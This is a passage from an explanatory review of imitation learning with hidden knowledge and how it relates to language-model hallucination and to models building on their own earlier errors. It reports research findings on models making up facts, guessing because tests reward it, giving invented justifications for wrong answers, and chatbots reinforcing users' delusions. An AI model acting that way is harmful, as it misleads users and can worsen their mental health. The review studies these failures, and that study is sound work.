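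E[Yₐ | X = x]

where x is the action the person was about to take and Yₐ is the result if they take a instead. To learn these values, an experimenter can stop people just before they act, record what they intended, and then randomise their action. In simulations of 1,000 plays, ordinary Thompson sampling won about 150 fewer times than the best possible player. A version that also received the gambler's intention lost about 11 wins, and one that started with the casino's ordinary win rates as well lost about one.

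In the second example, gamblers who choose machine 1 win more often than those who choose machine 2 (40 against 15 per cent), while a randomised test slightly favours machine 2 (37.5 against 35 per cent). The best policy is again to play whichever machine the gambler didn't intend to play, which wins 45 per cent of the time. A randomised trial finds the best single action for everyone, but a policy that also uses each person's intention can do better.

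The same method works for the 200 patients. Suppose a trial has established that 22.5 per cent die if everyone gets the treatment and 30 per cent if nobody does. Combining this with the log gives the two missing figures:

| Doctor's intention | Deaths if treated | Deaths if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| To treat | 33% | 42% |
| Not to treat | 12% | 18% |

Treatment helps in both rows, so the hospital should treat everyone, as the trial alone would have shown. The doctor's intention becomes useful if there is only enough medicine for half the patients. Treatment saves nine lives per 100 patients in the first row and six in the second, so the hospital should give the medicine to the patients the doctor wants to treat.

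The rule can use the doctor's choice as evidence about hidden facts because the doctor has seen the patient. Feeding a clone's own first choice into the rule instead would commit the self-delusion error.

The method needs a person at every decision, so it improves on the demonstrator without replacing them. Intentions must also mean the same thing in use as they did in the experiment. A doctor who knows that the system may overrule them might answer less carefully, or exaggerate to get a patient treated. Most hospital records have a single entry for the intention and the treatment, so past data can't show what happens when patients get a treatment their doctor didn't intend. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) noted that the casino method had worked on a toy example but that nobody had validated it on a realistic dataset. Bareinboim and colleagues have since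 developed the theory further, including the trade-off between getting the best result and letting people follow their own choices.

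## Language models trained on answers by people who know more

Companies usually build a chat model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning then teaches it to respond to requests, often from example answers that people wrote. Learning from these answers is behavioural cloning. Like the doctor at the bedside, the people who wrote them often knew things that the record leaves out.

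A hallucination is a false but plausible statement by a language model. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) describe a common conjecture that training a model on answers by people who know more than it does encourages hallucination, because the model learns to state facts it doesn't know. They list Leo Gao, writing in 2021, among the people who raised the idea.

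### Making up the missing fact

Gao's argument starts from the same kind of sum as the frog game. Write x for what the person writes, and h for the facts that the person had and the model lacks. A perfect clone writes x with probability

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h)

where the sum runs over the possible facts. One way to draw x from this distribution is to draw h from P(h) and then draw x from P(x | h). So the clone in effect makes up the missing fact and then writes with the confidence of someone who had looked it up.

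Suppose a writer answers 100 questions about birthdays, giving the right date for 90 people and "I don't know" for the other ten. A model trained to imitate the writer has learned 50 of the dates the writer knew. For the remaining 50 people, it can't tell which birthdays the writer knew, so it copies the writer's average behaviour. It answers "I don't know" about ten times, when it should do so all 50 times, and gives about 40 dates, nearly all of them wrong.

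The clone spreads its probability evenly over the possible dates, which is a correct forecast of what the writer would say. But the user sees only one date, in the same confident wording the writer would have used.

Imitation also affects how often a model asks for clarification. An assistant who has worked in an office for years rarely needs to ask which client the boss means, and a model trained to imitate that assistant will ask just as rarely, even without the same background. Developers can try to put all the background into the prompt, but if they forget something, the model guesses and nothing alerts them.

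### When the model knows more, or reasons differently

The demonstrator can also know less than the model. The model will then look up facts it already has, or say "I don't know" when it could have given the answer. This is usually less dangerous, but it wastes effort and may lead developers to underestimate the model. One model can have both problems, on different subjects.

Imitation can also go wrong when the person and the clone have the same information but differ in what they can work out from it. If people use a calculator for four-digit multiplication but not for two-digit multiplication, a clone will do the same, even if its own mental arithmetic is much better or much worse than theirs. A student and a teacher differ in the same way when the teacher already has the solution to a mathematics problem.

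Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example that fits this pattern. In ten trials, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. People can see the answer at a glance and seldom write out the steps. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and reliably finds one D. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's error to the model rather than to imitation. They say it is poorly suited to the task, partly because it processes text in chunks of several letters.

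### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Gekhman and colleagues tested the conjecture on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, with short factual questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out which questions the model could already answer, they asked each one with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 17 answers per set. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which was true of 36 per cent of the questions.

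They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, always paired with the true answer. They stopped training either when the score on separate questions peaked, which took five to ten passes through the data, or after 50 passes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to new questions for three of these training sets.

| Training facts the base model got right | All questions, early stop | All questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, early stop | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
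|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Never | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

A test question covers a "well-known fact" if the base model's most probable answer to it was always correct. After long training on unknown facts, the model got nearly half of these questions wrong, although every answer it had trained on was true.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so most of the harm came late in training. In mixed training sets, stopping early made the unknown facts almost harmless, and removing them made long training almost harmless too. Across all the training sets, a simple formula fitted the results well:

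accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of known facts learned) − 8.3 × (share of unknown facts learned)

Both shares are fractions of the whole training set. A similar pattern appeared on types of question not in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model probably learned a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence for a different mechanism, in which the words of a newly learned answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

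Gao's argument predicts that the clone will invent facts it lacks, but not that it will lose facts the model already had. The experiment therefore found an additional kind of damage, though it used only one model and short answers.

Gekhman and colleagues then took a training set in which half the questions were known and half were unknown, and replaced the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". The shares of all test questions given below are calculated from their figures.

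| Answers to unknown training questions | Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Early stop | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| True answer | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early stop | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Relabelling removed more than half the wrong answers, but also some correct ones. With early stopping, the model gave about 35 fewer wrong answers and about seven fewer correct ones per 100 questions. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

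### Where a guess comes from

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) hypothesized in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model learns one "blind guess" during fine-tuning that does as well as possible across all the unfamiliar examples, and that it gives that guess whenever a question is unfamiliar.

They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice exam questions with answers A to D. In one version, the answers to unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, half were B and half were C. Both models favoured the right answer on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers moved towards an even spread and the second's towards half B and half C. The two versions differed only in the answers to unfamiliar training questions, so those answers must have determined how the models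 guessed. In Gao's terms, those answers supplied the distribution from which the model drew the missing fact.

Kang and colleagues also ran three versions of a trivia task. As the questions became less familiar, a model trained on the true answers gave more wrong answers, while a model trained to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" said that more often instead. A third model trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but attached to random questions, used the phrase equally often however familiar the question was. So for a model to learn to say when it doesn't know, the expressions of doubt in its training data have to match the gaps in its own knowledge.

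### Does grading explain it instead?

Kalai and colleagues argue instead that hallucinations persist because developers' tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined work this way, and the tenth gives partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

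They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p > t. A threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of nine points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90 per cent sure.

Their account of pretraining is much closer to Gao's. They prove that a well-calibrated base model will make mistakes about facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, even if its training text contains no errors. Roughly, the error rate is at least the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, because that share indicates how many facts the model has never seen. If the share is 20 per cent, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of such facts wrong. The exact bound subtracts some correction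 terms, so with 100 million examples and perfect calibration it guarantees about 18 per cent for birthdays. In this proof, whoever wrote the text either gives the correct answer or says "I don't know", and, as in Gao's situation, the model has to imitate that writer without having seen every fact.

The two accounts use "calibrated" in different senses, so they sound more opposed than they are. Kalai and colleagues call a base model calibrated because its probabilities match the text, and they show that such a model must make errors. Gao calls a clone miscalibrated because the confidence of its wording doesn't match what it knows.

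The two explanations differ more on why the problem persists after pretraining, and experiments by Kang and colleagues support both. In the trivia task, changing the labels changed how often the model guessed, without any grading. The team also trained models by reinforcement learning, with 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. These models guessed on unfamiliar questions when "I don't know" also scored −3, but abstained when it scored 0.

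This happens because a random choice among four options scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. The first scheme is ordinary right-or-wrong grading on a different scale, since adding 3 to each score and dividing by 5 gives 1, 0 and 0. Under the second scheme, answering scores above 0 on average only if the model has more than a 60 per cent chance of being right.

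Mismatched demonstrations and grading can both cause guessing, so a developer who fixed only the demonstrations could bring the guesses back in a later round of training. Kalai and colleagues support their claim about grading with a proof and a survey of benchmarks, but neither shows how much of any particular model's guessing comes from grading.

### What the fixes need

Training a model to say "I don't know" requires finding out what that model doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to sort their questions by what the model knew. The labels also go out of date, because they would train a later model that knows more facts to deny knowing them. Long answers are even harder to prepare, because someone has to remove only the details the model doesn't know from, for example, a biography.

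Reinforcement learning removes the need to write these answers by hand, but something still has to judge whether the model's statements are true. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to do this, but it can lack the same facts as the main model. Kang and colleagues trained a reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, a different model with its own knowledge. That reward model scored answers on unfamiliar subjects much too high, which would teach the main model to invent more.

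They got better results by training the reward model on text from the base model it was built on, so that the examples came from a source with the same knowledge as the learner. That base model is usually wrong about unfamiliar subjects, so the reward model learned to score unfamiliar claims low. In biographies and plot summaries, the language model trained with it made far fewer false statements than one trained with the standard reward model, and about as many true ones.

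A poor reward can also teach unwanted behaviour unrelated to facts. The usual penalty treats all changes to the model alike. Gao suggested one that would penalise changes to the model's confidence lightly and other changes heavily.

A system with retrieval searches for documents and adds them to the prompt. This can supply the missing fact, much as giving the imitator the tip solves the frog game, but it helps only if the search finds the fact and the model uses it. Kalai and colleagues note that their analysis also covers models with search, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search fails.

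Retrieval can also do harm if developers use it to write the answers a model is fine-tuned on. Gekhman and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned a model on answers written either by the base model or by a version of it with retrieval. The answers written with retrieval made the model less factual. A likely reason is that they contained facts the base model lacked, so the version with retrieval was a better-informed demonstrator.

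### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched a test called AA-Omniscience that gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Guessing therefore pays only above 50 per cent confidence. The company also reports what it calls the hallucination rate, which *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, its October 2026 revision, defines as

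wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Out of the questions that a model didn't get right, this is the share that it answered wrongly, so it measures how often the model guesses when it lacks the answer. In late October it was 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November it was 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, the subject of Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

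A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows more. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second of all models for correct answers. We can see the trade-off by working out the full results for two models from their published scores, here rounded:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Guessing rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

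Claude Fable 5.1 wins if only correct answers count, and Gemini 4 Carbon wins if wrong answers lose points. This is the effect of grading that Kalai and colleagues describe. Artificial Analysis' overall index now does some of what they ask for. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10 per cent and not guessing a weight of 5 per cent. With these weights, a model that gets 60 per cent of the questions right and none wrong would gain from another guess only if its chance of being right were above about 56 per cent. But the index gives another 10 per cent to HLE-Diamond, a test where only right answers count.

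Guessing can also fall sharply without a matching gain in knowledge. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate of guessing fell from 92 to 51 per cent with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. We can't tell from these figures whether the drop came from different demonstrations, different rewards or something else.

Hallucination rates also depend heavily on the test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent and, a few hours later, 2 per cent. A rate calculated over all answers will be far lower than one calculated over only the questions a model failed to answer correctly.

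### Imitation as a safety proposal

Some researchers hope to make AI safe by having it imitate people. A system that acts only as a trustworthy person would act should cause disasters about as rarely as that person does. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, try to prove a version of this for a world that never resets, where a driving program has only one car to crash. Their imitator asks the demonstrator for help when it is unsure what the demonstrator would do. At each step, it does the following:

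1. It updates its beliefs about which policy the demonstrator follows, using only actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It keeps the most probable candidate policies. A setting, α, determines how many.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these candidates gives it, and takes the action with that probability.
4. With whatever probability is left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

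Suppose one candidate turns left with probability 0.9 and right with 0.1, and another turns left with probability 0.6 and right with 0.4. The imitator turns left with probability 0.6, turns right with 0.1 and asks with 0.3.

In the birthday example, if there are 365 equally likely candidates and each gives a different date a probability of one, an ordinary clone averages them and names a date at random. The imitator that takes the lowest probability always asks instead, because at least one candidate gives each date a probability of zero. This holds if α is small enough to keep all the candidates. The first step also rules out self-delusion about the demonstrator, because the imitator never treats its own choices as evidence of what the demonstrator would do.

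Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking shrinks towards zero over time and that, with high probability, the imitator's policy converges to the demonstrator's. They also prove an upper bound on the probability of any event under the imitator, which approaches zero as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator. A disaster that is extremely unlikely under the demonstrator therefore stays unlikely under the imitator, even while the imitator is still learning.

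In a simulation illustrating the method, a travel agent recommended restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million candidate policies. Over 32,768 time steps, which would include roughly 12,000 requests, it queried the agent an average of about 487 times, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

The proven limits are much weaker than this result. One theorem limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking. For this example, with equally likely candidates, that limit is about 10⁵⁰. The limit gets weaker as the demonstrator knows more separate facts. For 100 unknown birthdays, the right combination of dates would start with a probability of about one in 10²⁵⁶. The theorems also assume that the true policy is among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues consider unrealistic in many settings.

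### When the person has private knowledge

In the theorems, the demonstrator and the imitator respond to the same history of actions and observations. The demonstrator can still have some private knowledge. If the prize in the frog game were always in box 1 and only the expert knew it, the expert's policy would be "open box 1". The imitator could learn that policy by asking a few times, and would then win every round.

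The imitator runs into problems when the private fact keeps changing, as in the original game. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time. Its candidate policies come to agree, so it stops asking. Its policy converges to the expert's, as the theorems guarantee, but it still finds the frog only half the time.

The results about unlikely events don't cover this case, because they also require what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, which means that the effect of an action doesn't depend on who chose it. In the frog game, the effect seems to depend on who chose the action, because the record leaves out the tip.

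Asking for help doesn't prevent the failure either, because the imitator asks only when it is unsure how the person would behave, and here it is sure. For example, a crane operator might lower loads only when the ground is clear. An imitator that can't see the ground could learn exactly how often the operator lowers loads, stop asking for help, and lower a load onto someone.

Giving the imitator the operator's view would remove this problem. The method logs who made each choice, so engineers who don't know what is missing can at least check whether the same action in the same recorded situation turns out differently when the imitator chooses it than when the person does. In the frog game, the gap between 100 and 50 per cent would show up within a few rounds, but with the crane the first sign might be an accident.

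## Language models that build on their own earlier errors

When a chat model makes a mistake, the mistake stays in the conversation, and the model rereads it before each later reply. Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined fast-food assistant that tells a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer replies that the menu has tacos. The assistant agrees, but when the customer asks again, it repeats that cheeseburgers are on the menu. In their account, the assistant treats its own first answer as evidence about the menu, much as the bandit player treated its own early pulls as evidence of which arm was best.

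### Leaving out the words the model wrote

Suppose a user writes x₁, the model writes x₂ and the user replies with x₃. Let θ be a fact that the people who wrote the training text knew and the model doesn't. A model that predicts text in the ordinary way acts as if its belief about θ were

P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ, x₁) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

Ortega and colleagues show that the belief should instead be

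P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

The second formula leaves out the likelihood of the word the model wrote. That word still appears in the last factor, because the user's reply depends on it.

For example, a user asks who wrote an unsigned essay. The model gives Adams a probability of 0.6 and Brown 0.4. In the training text, people who name the author of such an essay are right 95 per cent of the time. The model picks a name at random according to its predictions and happens to write "Brown". If it treats this word as a person's, its belief in Brown becomes

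0.4 × 0.95 / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.93

If the model treats the word as its own, the belief stays at 0.40. Suppose the user then expresses doubt, and that users are three times as likely to do so when the answer is wrong. The doubt divides the odds of Brown by 3 in both cases.

| Treatment of the model's own word | Belief in Brown after writing it | After the user's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.93 | 0.81 |
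| Intervening | 0.40 | 0.18 |

The conditioning model's belief would fall below one half only after three independent doubts of this strength. As in the frog game, the error would be smaller if the demonstrators knew less. If the original writers were right 55 per cent of the time, writing "Brown" would raise the belief only from 0.40 to 0.45.

Chat software marks which words came from the user and which from the model, but the model still has to learn to use those marks. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a word and its intervened version as two different symbols, each with its own training signal. Three words with two possible values each then have 64 possible histories instead of 8. They also warn against putting a model's text into a later training set as if people had written it, since this would only confirm the model's biases. Retraining the padlock model on its own games worked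 because those games included real outcomes.

### Invented reasons for a wrong answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied what models write after a wrong answer. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4, then the leading models, three kinds of yes-or-no question, 500 of each. Whenever a model answered wrongly, it gave a reason. The researchers extracted the false claim from that reason and asked the same model about it in a new conversation.

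| Question | Right answer | GPT-4 wrong | False claims GPT-4 then rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | Yes | 75% | 93% |
| Did any senator for this state attend this college? | No | 87% | 74% |
| Do these flights connect two cities? | No | 88% | 94% |

In one case, GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. When asked separately, it said that 13 does not divide 9,677. ChatGPT got 60 per cent of the questions wrong. It rejected 67 per cent of its false claims on average, but only 37 per cent of those about primes. These rates may overstate what the models knew, because the right reply to every check on the prime and flight tasks was "no", so a model that tended to answer "no" would have done well.

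Self-delusion could explain the invented factor. People who write that a number isn't prime have usually found a factor, so a model that treats its own "no" as if such a person had written it will predict that a factor comes next. Self-delusion can't explain the "no" itself, because the model had not yet written anything that could mislead it.

Zhang and colleagues have a simpler explanation for that. Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95 per cent of the time, and a transformer can't do enough sequential computation before its first word to solve these problems reliably. When the prompt asked the models to think step by step, GPT-4's error rate fell from 83 to 4 per cent and ChatGPT's from 60 to 9. So most of the errors came from giving an answer before working it out. As before, GPT-4 rejected most of its remaining false claims, 55 of 58, when it saw them alone.

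The team attributes the false reasons to training that rewards coherent text, and to exposure bias, the language-model version of drift in behavioural cloning.

### Planted errors in a running total

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues used a task with no difficult steps. The prompt lists common words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. Each turn names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had made a mistake by turn 15 in more than half its runs.

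To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' past answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying an old error forward didn't by itself lower the score.

Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone had an effect. Planting errors in the history lowered accuracy further, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Length alone barely affected models with more than 200 billion parameters, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy.

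The prompt contains every number the model needs for the sums, but the writer's reliability could still be a hidden confounder. Suppose 99 per cent of writers are careful and get 1 per cent of their answers wrong, while the rest are careless and get half wrong. A model that imitates a randomly chosen writer starts with an error rate of 1.5 per cent. If its first answer is wrong and it treats that answer as evidence of which kind of writer it is imitating, its error rate rises to 17 per cent. After a second wrong answer, it rises to 48 per cent. If the model didn't treat its own answers as evidence about the writer, the rate would stay at 1.5 per cent. Sinha and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe the model as drifting towards a personality that makes errors, but their experiment doesn't measure what the model believes about the writer.

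The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models used thinking mode, in which they reason in writing before they answer. Accuracy at turn 100 was the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trains these models to produce the right result instead of the most likely continuation. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. The models' reasoning also didn't refer to their earlier answers, so they may have escaped the problem by ignoring those answers rather than interpreting them correctly.

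Other remedies worked less well. Asking non-thinking models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect. Asking models to check their previous total gave mixed results, partly because they made mistakes while checking. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but this is possible only because the task never requires anything older than the latest total.

The same team read annotated failures of AI agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning played a part in about 20 per cent of the failures on GAIA, 33 per cent on WebShop and 48 per cent on ALFWorld. These are rough estimates, because an agent that keeps repeating a failed search may be misled by its own record or may just have no better idea.

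### A wrong number in the model's own notes

Serval's *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (October 2026) followed this up with a simpler quantity than a running total. Qwen3-8B, without thinking mode, processed a series of records, numbering each one, and never lost count in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong value. When a reminder of the true count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

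The task told the model to carry its previous value forward, so using its own notes was reasonable, even though this looks like self-delusion. It was likewise reasonable for the robot to use its past actions to tell whether it had weighed the fruit. Serval does not establish whether the model treats the earlier number as authoritative, applies a rule of adding one, or continues a pattern.

In a later experiment, the model also lost count in 15 of 20 runs when a block of irrelevant text came before each message. Adding an exact reminder of the count after the block prevented every error, while adding neutral text of the same length left 19 runs with errors. When the model received only a single reminder, after its first error, five of 15 runs never recovered and four recovered but later went wrong again. The reminders came from the experimenter's program, which had access to the true count.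 A deployed system would need its own reliable source for the count.

Some errors came from neither source. The model also had to flag codes it had seen before, and its error rate on this task rose from about 0.2 per cent per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1 per cent afterwards. The rate still rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, but that left only five late errors on each of two machines. Longer contexts can apparently cause errors even when the model has made no earlier mistakes.

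### Months of conversation

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied 390,447 messages from real conversations of 19 people who had developed delusions, in the clinical sense, while using chatbots. Another language model labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusional idea. The researchers then fitted a statistical model of how each endorsement affects the chance of later ones.

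A user's message had a larger immediate effect on the chatbot than the chatbot's own earlier endorsements of delusions, but that effect halved within half a turn. The effect of the chatbot's own endorsements had a half-life of about 2.5 of its turns and accumulated as it made more of them. On average, these endorsements roughly tripled the odds that its next message would also endorse a delusion, a larger increase than any other influence in the conversations produced.

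These results don't show that the chatbot's earlier words caused the later ones. If a conversation stays on the same mystical theory for an hour, the topic alone may produce all the endorsements, even though the chatbot seems to be influencing itself. The topic would then be a hidden confounder in the researchers' analysis. They acknowledge this limitation and note that manipulating the chatbot's behaviour in an experiment would be unethical. The participants also came largely from a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them, so the figures don't describe ordinary users.

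### Who seems to have made the mistake

At least five explanations could account for parts of this evidence. Three are self-delusion, answering too early and long contexts. A fourth is that the model may have learned that good answers never correct themselves. A fifth is that wrong words may make related words more likely. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) takes this last view, arguing that a false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens learned associations between phrases, as a mention of "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely.

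An experimenter can separate some of these by keeping the error the same and changing who appears to have made it.

| Explanation | Does the apparent author matter? | Would a correct history of the same length do less harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-delusion | Yes | Yes |
| Habit of not correcting oneself | Yes | Yes |
| Word associations | No | Yes |
| Answering before computing | No | No |
| Long context | No | No |

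Chat models learn their side of the conversation from well-informed writers, while users are often mistaken. A model that treats all earlier text as evidence should therefore give a claim more weight when it appears in its own turn than in the user's. A model that correctly treated its own turns as interventions would give no weight to its own claim and some weight to the user's.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) ran this comparison on 14 models that don't reason before answering. The same error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", appeared either at the start of the model's own reply or in the user's message. On average, the models reached the right answer 64.5 per cent less often when the error was in their own reply. Reasoning models showed little or no difference, and a few did better with the error in their own reply.

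The result counts against word associations, early answering and long contexts as complete explanations, since all three would be the same in both conditions. It doesn't distinguish self-delusion from habit, but Tsui's other evidence favours habit. In the ordinary training sets Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two large sets of reasoning examples, the typical example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Training one model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced the gap by 76 per cent. Almost none of those examples were mathematical, but the tests were, so the model had apparently learned to correct itself rather than to do better arithmetic.

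Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89 per cent without any training. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 4.5 to 79 per cent, close to the 89 per cent it reached in thinking mode. This shows that the model could find the right answer, but it doesn't rule out self-delusion. A model that treats its own text as written by a knowledgeable person would also take "Wait" as a sign that this person had noticed a mistake.

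The two conditions also differ in that the model begins a new reply after a user's error, but after its own error it continues a reply that already looks finished. Tsui therefore makes claims only about the error's role in the conversation, not about who wrote it. Most of the errors were also planted. Models caught only 4 to 11 per cent of their own real mistakes when these appeared in a user's message, far below the rates that Zhang and colleagues found when they picked out the single false claim and asked about it directly. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) starts from Tsui's result and treats it as an open question why writing a word makes its error harder to detect.

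### Measuring belief as well as text

A model that has picked up a habit of consistency might keep defending an answer without becoming any surer of it, so an experimenter has to measure the model's confidence to detect self-delusion. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured it in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, using questions about the latitudes of cities. The model chose between two options, received either advice from a fictitious second model or a blank in its place, and then answered again. During the second answer, its first choice was either visible or hidden behind "xx".

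The main model, Gemma 3 12B, was about 0.21 more confident, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it could see its own choice. A model's own choice contains no new information, so the rise should have been zero, as in the second formula. The model changed its answer 13 per cent of the time when it could see its first choice and 33 per cent when it couldn't. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-preview were also more likely to keep an answer they could see, so reasoning doesn't always remove the effect.

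The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed its answer 33 per cent of the time when the answer was visible and 31 per cent when it was hidden. This comparison keeps the answer in the same position, which Tsui's experiment couldn't do. Gemma should have done the opposite, because agreement from another model is real evidence, unlike agreement with itself.

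Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model was just copying. When they replaced its answer to a very easy question with the wrong one, it switched away from that answer 75 per cent of the time. They propose that the model treats a visible answer as a stand-in for the evidence that led to it, which is close to the definition of self-delusion. But they also describe a drive for consistency, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Self-delusion also doesn't explain their finding that the model changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have when the advice disagreed with it. The fast-food assistant shows both tendencies, giving in at once and then going back to its old answer.

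In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (November 2026), Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly gave four open models their own earlier wrong answers along with documents that contained the right one. When the wrong answer appeared as the assistant's confident statement, the accuracy of one model, Nemotron, fell by 16 percentage points. When a user insisted on the same answer and asked for confirmation, it fell by 33 points. The error therefore did more harm when it came from the user, which is the reverse of Tsui's result. But the user's message was also more forceful, so the study can't separate the effect of the speaker from that of the wording.

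The wording of the earlier answer mattered even when the speaker stayed the same. When the documents were on topic but didn't contain the answer, the models that committed to an answer repeated the earlier one 59 per cent of the time if the assistant had called it a guess, and 82 per cent if it had stated it as fact. The earlier answer was the same in both versions, so the wording shouldn't affect a model that doesn't treat its own words as evidence. It would affect a model that takes a confident tone as a sign of knowledge, but also one that has learned to keep its tone consistent.

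A sharper test would vary how much the writers of the training text knew. One could train identical models on text whose writers name the right person either 95 or 55 per cent of the time, in the same confident style, and then measure how much each model believes a name after writing it. If self-delusion is the cause, that belief should rise a lot in the first model and only a little in the second, as in the essay example. If the cause is a habit of consistency, both models should behave about the same. The experiments described above did not vary the writers' knowledge, so they show that models give their own words too much weight, but not why.

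### Do errors have to pile up?

A well-known argument holds that language models must fail at long outputs. If each token has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a text of 100 tokens is entirely correct only 37 per cent of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens almost never. Self-conditioning would make this worse, because the error rate would rise as the text got longer.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that most tokens are easy and that a text depends on a few important ones, such as a factual claim or a logical step. If k of the n tokens are important, they estimate

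P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key is the error rate for important tokens and e_non the much lower rate for the rest. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has 20 important ones with an error rate of 1 per cent, and the others are always right. The whole text is then correct 82 per cent of the time. If a longer text needs no more important decisions, its reliability doesn't fall at all.

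The argument is weakest on how k grows. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9 per cent of tokens depend on distant context, and predict that this share is stable. But if the share is stable, k grows in proportion to length, so reliability still declines exponentially, though more slowly. With 9 per cent important tokens, the same calculation gives a reliability of 40 per cent for 1,000 tokens and about 0.01 per cent for 10,000. Arbuzov and colleagues present slower than proportional growth in k as a hypothesis, and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their formula on a single benchmark.

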